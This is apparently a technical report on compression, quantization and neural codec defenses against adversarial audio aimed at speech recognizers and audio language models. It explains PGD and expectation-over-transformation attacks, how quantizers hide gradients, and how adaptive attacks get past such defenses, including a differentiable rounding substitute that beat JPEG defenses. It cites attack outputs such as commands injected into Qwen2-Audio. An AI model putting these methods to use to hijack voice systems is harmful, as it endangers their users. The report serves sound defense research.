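# Compression, quantization and neural codec resynthesis as defenses against adversarial audio

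## Adversarial audio and where a codec stands in the pipeline

An adversarial audio example is a recording with a small, computed alteration that makes a machine transcribe it wrongly while people still hear the original words. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrate this with a pair of clips on their web page *Audio Adversarial Examples*. People hear "without the dataset the article is useless" in both clips, though a listener who concentrates can make out a slight difference. Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer (a model that turns speech into text), transcribes the original correctly but transcribes the altered copy as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The page also has four seconds of a Bach cello suite, for which DeepSpeech outputs no words, and an altered copy that it transcribes as "speech can be embedded in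 music".

Alterations this slight look easy to destroy, and many proposed defenses try to do so by compressing the recording, rounding its sample values, lowering its sampling rate, or passing it through a neural codec. A neural codec is a trained encoder, quantizer and decoder that stores audio as a few discrete codes and rebuilds it from them. Defenses that alter the audio before the model receives it are called transformation defenses. How well they appear to work depends heavily on how they are tested.

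### The perturbation and its size

A recording can be represented as a list of samples x, scaled so that full amplitude is 1. The attacker computes an adversarial perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and submits x + δ. No sample may change by more than the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 0.001, a sample in a 16-bit recording can change by at most about 33 of the 32,768 steps between zero and full amplitude.

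To find δ, the attacker treats the recognizer as a function f and picks a loss L that grows as the model's output moves away from a given text. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do, so the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximizes L(f(x + δ), y), where y is what the speaker said. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific transcript t and minimizes L(f(x + δ), t). Both searches use projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each sample would help. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts back whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats.

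Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper behind the demonstration page, made the budget part of the search. Once they had a perturbation that worked under one cap, they lowered the cap and carried on until they found no solution. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and got DeepSpeech to output every one of them. (Untargeted attacks did not interest them much, since a recognizer that writes "sentense" for "sentence" does little to help an adversary.)

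Carlini and Wagner's average distortion was −31 dB, measured by comparing the loudest sample of δ with the loudest sample of x. A more negative number means a quieter perturbation, and at −31 dB the perturbation peaks at about 3% of the speech's peak. This is different from the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power. That ratio is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the mean square of x over the mean square of δ, so it rises as the perturbation gets quieter. For example, if a recording has a peak of 1 and a root-mean-square level of 0.1, and the perturbation moves every sample by exactly 0.001, the peak measure is −60 dB and the signal-to-noise ratio is 40 dB.

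### Counting errors and counting successes

The usual measure for untargeted attacks is word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100% because added words count. In one test in *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021), DeepSpeech's WER averaged 103% because its transcripts were longer than the speech.

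A high WER might come from the perturbation's structure or just from its loudness, so a good test includes random noise of the same size. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran that control in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They tested the base version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, with no defense on 1,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks.

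| Budget ε | WER, random noise | WER, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% |

Noise has almost no effect here, so the damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the change rather than its size. The damage also depends on the model. The same procedure at ε = 0.001 raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, another recognizer, only from 3.94% to 10.06%. The change is no longer subtle at the largest budget, ε = 0.02, where PESQ, a standard score of perceived speech quality, was 1.59, compared with 4.64 on clean audio and 4.12 at ε = 0.001.

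For targeted attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. The criteria for success vary. Carlini and Wagner accepted only an exact match with the target phrase, while *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) accepts any output that contains the target string.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) uses two definitions of attack success on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes speech audio directly as input. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output exactly matches the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under the model, exceeds the 99th percentile for clean audio. By the untargeted definition, plain random noise at ε = 0.1 succeeds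 17.15% of the time, which is the baseline for judging the computed perturbation's 62.75%.

Their ε also has a different meaning in the targeted experiments. It caps the amplitude of the entire input, which is two or four seconds of computed noise with no speech underneath. These inputs made Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in every trial, at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

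Counting an attack as successful only when the transcript exactly matches the attacker's phrase can make a defense look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner fitted a refined version of their attack to one simple method of turning the recognizer's probabilities into text. When DeepSpeech used a different decoding method, the transcripts were often closer to the attacker's phrase than to the original, but not identical to it. These attempts count as failures under exact match, though the user would still get a useless transcript. When a defense reduces targeted success to zero, the WER is still needed to show how inaccurate the transcripts are.

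### What the attacker knows

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of attacks on voice systems, divides a recognizer into five parts: task, preprocessing, feature extraction, model and decoder. In its terms, a white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker some of them, a black-box attacker only the task, and a no-box attacker nothing. But *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing.

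An attacker without the model's weights can query the system many times and estimate gradients from its outputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Abdullah and colleagues found that perturbations from gradient-based attacks on speech recognizers almost never transferred, even between two copies that they trained separately on the same data with the same settings and random seeds. Their experiments predate today's speech language models, several of which start from the same Whisper encoder, so the finding may not apply to them.

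A separate distinction matters more for defenses. Let C be the transformation. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker computes δ against f alone, and the defender applies C only afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes δ against the whole chain f(C(x + δ)). An attack can be white-box and non-adaptive at once: Prescott and colleagues use the term that way for PGD that has every weight of the recognizer and ignores the codec. (In the scheme of Abdullah and colleagues, where preprocessing is one of the five parts, such an attacker would only be grey-box.)

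Carlini and Wagner's early results already showed the gap between attacks that ignore a defense and attacks that account for it. Their quietest examples stopped working when they added random noise weak enough that ordinary recordings were still transcribed correctly. They then recomputed the examples with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attacker's loss over many random versions of a transformation, in this case many draws of noise. The new examples survived noise at −30 dB, but their perturbations were about 10 dB louder.

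### How a speech language model takes in audio

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and a text-only language model answers the transcript. An attack on a cascade has to work through the transcript. A speech language model processes audio without transcribing it first. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models by whether they receive the audio as continuous vectors or as discrete tokens.

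Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, feeds its language model continuous vectors. According to *Voxtral* (2025), the software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records the energy in 128 frequency bands every 160 samples. An encoder based on Whisper large-v3 turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors a second, and an adapter reduces their number by a factor of four before they reach the language model. Qwen2-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder, while its successor Qwen3-Omni has a newly trained one, according to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025). Gradients can pass through the whole Qwen2-Audio pipeline, and Sadasivan and colleagues computed them from the output text back to the audio samples, which is all that PGD needs.

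Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, represents audio as discrete tokens. Its codec, Mimi, divides 24 kHz audio into 12.5 frames a second and encodes each frame as eight codes using residual vector quantization (RVQ), in which each stage picks the nearest entry in a learned codebook and passes on only what that entry failed to capture. According to *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, the first codebook carries the content of the speech and the other seven its acoustic detail, at a total of 1.1 kilobits per second, or 100 codes a second of 11 bits each. Other models get their tokens by clustering the output of a speech encoder. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey, places tokens like Mimi's in the same lineage as MP3 and Opus, so the tokenizer in a model like Moshi is related to the compressors that people propose as defenses.

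*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the encoders tested, one second of speech takes 819,200 bits as continuous vectors and 650 bits as tokens, although much of the larger number is numerical redundancy. The more compact code did not improve recognition in ordinary background noise. On the noisy recordings of the CHiME-4 test, the same language model had a WER of 9.13% with discrete tokens and 5.43% with continuous features from the same encoder. Ordinary noise is not an adversarial perturbation, but the result counts against the assumption that quantization brings robustness by itself.

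### Three places for a codec

An operator may add a codec as a defense in front of a model that would work without it. In resynthesis, the operator passes audio through a neural codec and gives the model the rebuilt waveform. The operator chooses the codec, its bitrate, the number of RVQ stages, and whether those settings stay fixed or vary at random. The attacker controls only the input waveform. The attacker may not know that the codec is there, which is what the non-adaptive test assumes. But MP3 is a public standard and anyone can download EnCodec, a widely used neural codec, so a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker not knowing. Sadasivan and colleagues, who tried EnCodec as a possible defense against their own attack, warn that an attacker who knows of such measures can design around them.

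A codec may also be part of the delivery channel. Roh and colleagues note that messaging apps re-encode voice notes to Opus, internet calls use Opus or the older telephone codec G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. These codecs were not added for security, and the model's operator may have no control over them. Roh and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the target model for computing gradients but cannot alter the running system, and who delivers the audio by uploading a file or placing a call. Because the attacker doesn't know the exact bitrate, their attack draws one at random from 16 to 128 kilobits per second during the search, which is another use of EOT. Calls degrade audio in other ways too, and Abdullah and colleagues list static interference, dropped packets and jitter along with compression.

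In a model like Moshi, the codec is the tokenizer, so the language model receives only codes and never a rebuilt waveform. An attacker cannot start with an undefended version of the model, because the language model has no other way to take in sound, so every gradient attack from the waveform has to deal with the quantizer. An attacker who could insert codes directly would avoid this problem, but one who can only supply sound must find a waveform that the encoder maps to the right codes. However, the codec cannot vary from one request to the next, since the model learned to use its particular codes. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* kept Moshi's codec, Mimi, frozen while retraining the rest of the model for Hindi, so whatever an attacker learns about Mimi's codebooks in one model should be useful against the other.

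### Removal or obstruction

Prescott and colleagues point out that an attack can fail against a transformation C for two reasons. C may have removed the perturbation, in the strong sense that no δ within the budget makes f(C(x + δ)) go wrong, or a harmful δ may exist that the attacker's search did not find. Quantizers make the second case likely, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the gradient through the quantizer is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction in which to step. Such missing or misleading gradients are called obfuscated gradients. Both cases produce a low attack success rate and a low WER, but the defense holds against a better search only if C removed the perturbation.

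Sadasivan and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps distinguish removing adversarial noise from changing the audio in a way the attack wasn't optimized for. They rotated their adversarial noise in time, moving the end of the clip to the front. The noise stopped working, even though rotation keeps every sample. When they included random rotations in the search, they found noise that worked under rotation, so removal cannot explain the original failure. A codec does discard information, so removal is possible there, and only tests with strong attacks can show whether it explains the noise's failure.

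## What each transformation does to the signal

Every transformation defense discards part of the recording. Whether this removes the perturbation depends on where in the signal the perturbation is, and some transformations can make it larger.

### Rounding the samples

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, define quantization as rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of a factor q. They reason that rounding should disrupt a perturbation because perturbations are usually small in amplitude. With q = 256, a 16-bit recording has about 256 possible sample values instead of 65,536, roughly as many as an 8-bit recording.

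Suppose quantization rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, and an attacker adds 50 to a sample. If the sample was 1000, it becomes 1050, and both values round to 1024, so the change vanishes. If the sample was 1140, it becomes 1190. 1140 rounds down to 1024 but 1190 rounds up to 1280, so the change grows from 50 to 256.

The following derivation of the general case is this report's own. Assume that the samples are spread evenly over many steps, each 256 wide. Adding 50 to a sample changes the output only if the sample lies less than 50 below a rounding boundary, which has probability 50/256, or about 20%. Rounding therefore erases the change in about 80% of samples and enlarges it about fivefold, to 256, in the rest. The average change is 50/256 × 256 = 50, the same as the attacker's original change.

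Rounding increases the power of the perturbation. The mean square of the output change is 50/256 × 256², or 12,800, against 2,500 before rounding. The original perturbation accounts for 2,500 of that, and the other 10,300 is scatter around it. In effect, rounding keeps the perturbation and adds noise about four times as powerful. Noise can break an adversarial example, as Carlini and Wagner found with their quietest ones, but an attacker can usually make the example more robust by allowing a somewhat louder perturbation.

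Quantizing to multiples of 256 rounds every sample between −128 and 128 to zero, so a change of 50 disappears completely in pauses where the recording stays within ±78. Elsewhere, an attacker who knows the step size can move a sample from 1140 to 1153, a change of only 13, and shift its rounded value by 256. About 39% of evenly spread samples lie within 50 of a rounding boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 50 can push any of those samples to the next level and leave the rest alone.

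### Downsampling and smoothing

Audio sampled at 16 kHz can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz, half the sampling rate. To downsample it to 8 kHz, software filters out everything above 4 kHz and then keeps every other sample. The defense then interpolates back to 16 kHz, the rate the model expects, but the band from 4 to 8 kHz stays empty. A low-pass filter can remove the same frequencies without changing the sampling rate. The rationale, according to Chen and colleagues, is that voices occupy lower frequencies than perturbations do.

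Downsampling to 8 kHz removes frequencies above 4 kHz. As a defense, it assumes that attackers put their perturbations in that range, but they can put them elsewhere. Downsampling with a fixed filter is linear, so C(x + δ) = C(x) + C(δ), and it removes a perturbation at 5 kHz but passes one at 3 kHz regardless of the speech. It also removes part of the speech, since sounds like "s" have much of their energy above 4 kHz.

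Average smoothing replaces each sample with the mean of the k samples around it. It is also linear, and it acts as a crude low-pass filter. With k = 3, a perturbation that alternates between +50 and −50 shrinks to about ±17, because each average contains two values of one sign and one of the other. A perturbation that stays at +50 for many samples in a row remains at +50.

Median smoothing takes the middle value of neighboring samples instead of their mean. If three neighboring samples are 100, 110 and 120 and the attacker raises the middle one by 50, the median rises by only 10, from 110 to 120. But if the attacker raises all three samples by 50, the median also rises by 50. The median is piecewise linear rather than linear, because the speech determines which sample becomes the output. As long as the order of the samples stays the same, the output follows one of them exactly.

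### MP3

MP3 also rounds, but it rounds frequency coefficients, with a step size that varies across the spectrum. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes how codecs of this type generally work. The encoder transforms the waveform into time-frequency coefficients, quantizes them using a model of human hearing, and packs the result into as few bits as possible. The decoder reverses the transform.

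MP3 first splits the audio into 32 frequency bands with a bank of filters, then splits each band into 18 narrower ones with a second transform. Every 576 samples become 576 coefficients, each covering about 14 Hz at a 16 kHz sampling rate. Both steps are linear and lose almost no information.

The encoder then estimates how much noise it can add to each group of neighboring coefficients without a listener noticing. The estimate relies on masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds inaudible if they are close to it in frequency or come just before or after it. It also accounts for the level below which people hear nothing even in silence.

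The encoder loses information during bit allocation. It chooses a step size for each group of coefficients, rounds them, and counts the bits. If there are too many, it makes all the steps coarser. If the rounding noise in some group then exceeds what masking would hide, it makes the steps in that group finer and counts again. At low bitrates no choice of steps both meets the bit limit and keeps the noise masked, so the noise becomes audible. The MP3 standard fixes the file format and the decoder but lets encoders use their own model of hearing, so two encoders at the same bitrate can discard different parts of the signal.

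Suppose MP3 rounds one group of coefficients in steps of 200. (Real MP3 steps grow with the size of the coefficient.) A perturbation that adds 60 to an empty coefficient rounds to zero. If the same 60 is added to a speech coefficient of 1,250, the sum of 1,310 rounds to 1,400, while 1,250 alone would round to 1,200, so the perturbation has grown to 200. MP3 reliably erases a perturbation only in coefficients that it rounds to zero. Where the speech is strong enough to leave nonzero values, the perturbation is as likely to survive as it is under plain rounding.

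### The masking argument

The argument for MP3 as a defense is that attackers hide the perturbation where people cannot hear it, and codecs save bits by discarding what people cannot hear. Compression should therefore remove the perturbation and keep the speech.

*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) credits this idea to Schönherr and colleagues, whose attack places its perturbation below the threshold of hearing. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument for MP3 and for AMR, a codec for phone calls. The paper extends the argument from images, where compression designed around human vision had weakened small perturbations.

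The argument fits attacks like Schönherr's well but fits PGD less well, because PGD caps how far each sample may move, and that cap does not measure audibility. PGD therefore does not favor masked frequencies, and at larger budgets people can hear the result. Codecs also keep some sound that listeners can't hear, which weakens the argument. Under a loud vowel, a listener may miss a fairly strong perturbation, but the codec keeps the large coefficients there, so part of the perturbation gets through. An attacker who knows the codec can target those places.

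As a control, Andronic and colleagues mixed speech with four kinds of ordinary noise and compressed it to MP3 at 24 kilobits per second (kbps). Compression increased the errors every time. With white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, for example, the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of words, rose from 32.7% to 51.2%. Since MP3 had reduced errors on adversarial audio, they concluded that it diminishes only adversarial noise.

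A simpler explanation is that compression itself hurts this recognizer, which was trained on uncompressed speech. At 30 dB, where the added noise is faint, MP3 still raised the error rate from 19.1% to 29.1%. The control is therefore weak evidence about whether MP3 removes ordinary noise. The experiment doesn't test masking either. By the paper's own estimate, most of the adversarial examples had a negative signal-to-noise ratio before compression, meaning the perturbation was louder than the speech. MP3 improved that ratio, but it can't have done so by discarding sounds too quiet to hear.

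### AMR and Opus

Zeghidour and colleagues contrast codecs like MP3 with parametric codecs, which describe speech by the settings of a synthesizer and aim to sound similar without matching the waveform sample by sample. AMR (Adaptive Multi-Rate) falls between the two types. Its narrowband version works at 8 kHz, so it discards everything above 4 kHz. It splits the speech into frames of 160 samples, or 20 milliseconds, and encodes each in 95 to 244 bits, for a bitrate of 4.75 to 12.2 kbps.

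Most of those bits describe a ten-coefficient filter that imitates the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and the signal that drives the filter. For every 40 samples, the encoder builds the driving signal from a scaled copy of that signal's recent past, which captures the pitch of the voice, plus a few pulses (ten at the highest bitrate, two at the lowest). It synthesizes speech from candidate signals and keeps the one that comes closest to the original, using a weighting that tolerates more error where the speech is strong.

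A perturbation survives AMR only if it changes the filter, the pitch copy, the pulses or their scaling. Small perturbations often change none of these. When a perturbation does change one, the resulting change in the synthesized speech can be larger than the perturbation, and it can spread to later frames because they copy from the altered signal.

Opus contains two codecs. SILK, which Skype developed for speech, uses linear prediction, the same kind of vocal-tract filter as AMR, and covers frequencies up to 8 kHz. CELT suits music and general audio and uses a frequency transform, as MP3 does, but on shorter frames. CELT encodes the energy of each frequency band separately and spends the remaining bits on the detail within the band. A perturbation that raises a band's energy therefore still affects the decoded audio, even when few bits remain for detail. A hybrid mode uses SILK below 8 kHz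 and CELT above.

The Opus encoder picks a mode based on the bitrate and its estimate of whether the input is speech or music. At very low bitrates it also narrows the frequency range. Opus therefore transforms the signal differently at 16 kbps than at 128 kbps, which matters when comparing studies that used different settings.

For MP3 and its successor AAC, Chen and colleagues distinguish constant bitrate from variable bitrate, where the user sets a quality level and the encoder uses as many bits as it needs. A perturbation makes a recording harder to encode. A variable-bitrate encoder can use more bits to compensate, which helps preserve the perturbation, whereas at constant bitrate the perturbation and the speech must share a fixed number of bits.

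### Neural codecs

A neural codec learns from data what to keep. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, a codec developed at Meta that takes audio at 24 kHz. Its encoder shortens the signal in four steps, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so it outputs one vector for every 320 samples, or 75 a second. Each vector has 128 numbers, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023). The quantizer replaces each vector with a few codes, and the decoder, which mirrors the encoder, turns the codes back into a waveform. Whisper takes audio at 16 kHz, so placing EnCodec in front of it also requires resampling before and after the codec.

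The encoder and decoder are both nonlinear. Depending on the surrounding speech, the encoder might amplify or suppress a small change to the waveform before it reaches the quantizer. Each vector the encoder produces also depends on more audio than its own 320 samples, so a perturbation in one place can alter codes elsewhere.

The training objective determines what the decoder rebuilds. Défossez and colleagues penalized differences from the original in the waveform and the spectrogram, and added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real audio from rebuilt audio. This is called adversarial training, but it is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Training against the discriminator pushes the decoder to produce natural-sounding detail, even detail that differs from the original. This is part of why neural codecs sound good at low bitrates. In listening tests by Zeghidour and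 colleagues, their codec SoundStream at 3 kbps outperformed Opus at 12 kbps.

The final version of Mimi, the codec that the French laboratory Kyutai built for Moshi, drops the penalties for differing from the original and trains only against the discriminator. Scores that compare the output with the input got much worse, but listeners rated the sound much higher. This training therefore does little to make Mimi reproduce a perturbation sample by sample. Mimi may still preserve the features that mislead a recognizer, because the discriminator can rate speech as realistic even when the words are wrong.

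### Residual vector quantization

In an example from Zeghidour and colleagues, a codec running at 6 kbps and 75 frames a second has 80 bits for each frame. A single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries, too many to be practical. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) instead uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each, with 10 bits per choice. The method has been around since the 1980s, according to *Neural audio codecs*, a Kyutai tutorial (Volhejn, 2025).

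Let E be the encoder, G the decoder, and C₁ to C_N the codebooks, where N is the RVQ depth. In the notation of Prescott and colleagues, the steps are:

- r₁ = E(x)
- qₖ = the entry e in Cₖ that minimizes ‖rₖ − e‖
- rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ
- z = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N
- x̂ = G(z)

The decoder receives z, the sum of the chosen entries.

A one-dimensional example shows what this does to small changes. Let the first codebook be {−1, 0, 1} and the second {−0.3, 0, 0.3}.

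| Input | First entry | Remainder | Second entry | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.53 | 1 | −0.47 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

A change of 0.05 in the input disappears between 0.20 and 0.25 but becomes 0.4 between 0.48 and 0.53. As with rounding, the average change in the output is still 0.05 if the inputs are evenly spread between −1 and 1. This is because the output jumps by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on each side of zero, and these jumps add up to 2.0, the width of the input range.

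The vectors that a real codec quantizes may not be so evenly spread. EnCodec's training includes a commitment loss, which penalizes the encoder for producing vectors far from the codebook entries. To the extent that this works, the vectors for clean speech lie away from the boundaries between entries, and quantization should remove small changes more often than the even-spread calculation implies. An attacker who optimizes against the codec would still look for the frames near a boundary.

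The change from 0.48 to 0.53 also changes both codes, because the second stage quantizes a different remainder. This matters for a model like Moshi that receives codes directly. If an early stage picks a different code, every later code can change too.

Adding codebooks brings the output closer to the input, including whatever the attacker added. With a third codebook {−0.1, 0, 0.1}, the inputs 0.48 and 0.53 decode to 0.4 and 0.6, a jump half as large as with two codebooks. But 0.20 and 0.26, which both decoded to 0.3 with two codebooks, now decode to 0.2 and 0.3. Codecs with fewer codebooks lose more of the perturbation but also more of the speech, and the results of testing this trade-off on recognizers depend on the attack.

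DAC, the Descript Audio Codec, changes how the quantizer searches its codebooks. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023), in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, found that EnCodec at 24 kbps left part of its codebooks underused, so its output carried less information than its nominal bitrate suggests. DAC projects each vector down to a few dimensions, such as eight, scales it to unit length, and looks up the nearest codebook entry in that space. A perturbation that doesn't change the direction of this short vector at a given stage doesn't change the code at that stage. Kumar and colleagues also observed that each added codebook supplied finer detail than the last.

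Mimi departs from the equations above by running its first codebook in parallel with an RVQ chain and adding the two outputs. The first codebook carries the content of the speech and learns to match features from WavLM, a model trained on speech, while the chain carries acoustic detail. Mimi uses this design because audio quality suffered when the content codebook came first in a single RVQ chain. Because the two run in parallel, a flipped content code does not by itself change the codes in the acoustic chain.

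*Narrowband Voice Communication Using Streaming Neural Compression* (2026) describes an alternative, finite scalar quantization, which rounds each latent dimension to a fixed grid and needs no learned codebook. This is the same operation as the sample rounding at the start of this section, applied to the encoder's output instead of the waveform.

### Bitrates, and how much room they leave

The bitrate of an RVQ codec is the number of frames per second times the number of codebooks times the bits per code. At 75 frames per second, EnCodec with 6 codebooks of 1,024 entries (10 bits per code) uses 75 × 6 × 10 = 4,500 bits per second, or 4.5 kbps. *CodecSep* (2025) reports the same frame rate and codebook size for the 24 kHz version of DAC, so its bitrate is the same with the same number of codebooks.

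| Codec | Frames per second | Codebooks | Bits per code | Bitrate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoundStream | 75 | 8 | 10 | 6.0 kbps |
| EnCodec | 75 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 kbps |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 75 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 kbps |
| DAC, 44.1 kHz | 86 | 9 | 10 | 7.7 kbps |
| Mimi, as in Moshi | 12.5 | 8 | 11 | 1.1 kbps |
| Mimi, full depth | 12.5 | 32 | 11 | 4.4 kbps |

Prescott and colleagues chose 6 codebooks for EnCodec and DAC and 32 for Mimi to match their bitrates. Classical codecs are hard to match at such low bitrates, because MP3 goes no lower than 8 kbps and Opus was designed for bitrates above 4.5 kbps.

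The 4.5 kbps setting uses six codebooks, a number that EnCodec's training also did not include. Défossez and colleagues trained the model at 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 kbps, which means 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 codebooks. The decoder can still process a sum of six entries, but it was not trained to do so. SoundStream's training draws the number of codebooks at random from every value up to the maximum, and DAC's does so for half of the training examples.

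At 4.5 kbps, EnCodec destroys most of the information in a perturbation. It uses 60 bits for each frame of 320 samples, so a frame has at most 2⁶⁰ possible encodings. With ε = 0.001, a 16-bit sample can move by at most 32 whole steps in either direction, so it has 65 possible values and the frame has about 2¹⁹²⁷ possible perturbations. Nearly all of these must share their codes with an enormous number of others. However, an attacker needs only one perturbation that produces a harmful set of codes, and this counting argument doesn't rule that out.

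### Linear, piecewise-constant and random steps

These transformations combine linear, piecewise-constant and random steps. A linear step has the same effect on the perturbation whatever the speech is. The output of a piecewise-constant step stays constant over ranges of input and jumps between them, and these are the steps that obstruct PGD. A random step gives different results for the same input.

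| Transformation | Linear steps | Piecewise-constant steps | Random steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding samples | none | rounding | none |
| Downsampling, average smoothing | all | none | none |
| Median smoothing | none (piecewise linear) | none | none |
| Adding noise | the addition | none | the noise |
| MP3 | frequency transforms | choice of step sizes, rounding | none |
| AMR | resampling | choice of filter, pitch and pulses | none |
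| Opus | resampling, CELT's transform | choice of mode, quantization | none |
| Neural codec with RVQ | resampling | choice of codebook entries | none at fixed depth |

Chen and colleagues' labels "differentiable" and "non-differentiable" don't match this table. They call a transformation differentiable if standard machine learning software can pass usable gradients through it, so median smoothing counts although it isn't linear. They class all the classical codecs as non-differentiable.

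Few of these defenses are random. Added noise is the only random waveform transformation that Chen and colleagues tested. Their own proposal, feature compression, groups similar frames of the features that a model computes from the audio and replaces each group with its average. It is also random, because the grouping starts from randomly chosen frames. The codecs give the same output every time for the same file and settings, so an attacker with the same software can check in advance whether a perturbation survives. An operator can make the result uncertain by choosing the bitrate or the RVQ depth at random for each request. This requires no retraining for a codec that was trained at many depths.

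## How quantization hides gradients and how attackers recover them

If a defense rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, the values 1139, 1140 and 1141 all become 1024. A tiny change to any of these inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative there is zero. At 1152, halfway between 1024 and 1280, the output jumps and the derivative does not exist. *FaceGuard* (2021), a paper on deepfake detection, derives the same behavior for the rounding step in JPEG image compression. Choosing the nearest codebook entry in a neural codec also has this effect.

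One such step is enough to erase the gradient of the whole chain. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss L with respect to the recording x is

∇L(f(C(x))) = J(x)ᵀ · g

where f is the recognizer, C is the transformation, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio that comes out of C. J(x) is a matrix with the derivative of every output sample of C with respect to every input sample. If C ends in a rounding step, every entry of J(x) is zero, and so is the product, however large g is.

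Prescott and colleagues start their PGD attacks at a random point within the budget and move each sample by the sign of its gradient. If the gradients were zero, the attack would return its initial random noise. Such noise barely affects Whisper, so the defense would look almost perfect even if it removed none of the perturbation.

But an attacker isn't limited to vanishingly small changes. Moving the sample from 1140 to 1153 shifts the output by 256, even though the derivative at 1140 is zero. The error rate under any one attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues for attacks in general.

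### The JPEG precedent

JPEG does to images roughly what MP3 does to sound. It transforms blocks of 8 × 8 pixels into frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size that is generally larger for fine detail, and rounds. Several groups proposed compressing images with JPEG before classifying them, hoping to remove the perturbation while keeping what matters for recognizing the image. *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* (Das, 2017) presented the idea to a general audience, and Das and his colleagues later proposed the same defense for audio in *ADAGIO*.

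In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, pointed out that the earlier work had not considered an attacker who adapts to the compression. Every lossy step in JPEG except rounding already has a usable derivative. They replaced rounding with

approx(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For x = 1.4, this gives 1.064 instead of 1, with a slope of 0.48 instead of 0. It never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. With this substitute, attackers could compute gradients through all of JPEG and use ordinary gradient attacks.

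They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations limited to 7/255 of the pixel range. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier chose one specific wrong class out of 1,000. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Perturbation computed against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
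| Classifier behind JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

In the top row's test, JPEG looks like an excellent defense, although at quality 25 it lowered accuracy on clean images from 70.7% to 60.2%. The middle row shows that an attack can fit one compression setting too closely, since the perturbations for quality 25 failed almost everywhere else. For the bottom row, Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four settings, giving more weight to those where the attack was doing badly, and the resulting images worked at every setting. An operator who plans to pick a codec's bitrate at random should therefore expect an attacker to train on the whole range of bitrates.

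### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) generalized from such cases in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Earlier work used "gradient masking" for any defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye et al. reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily has this effect, and they distinguish three causes.

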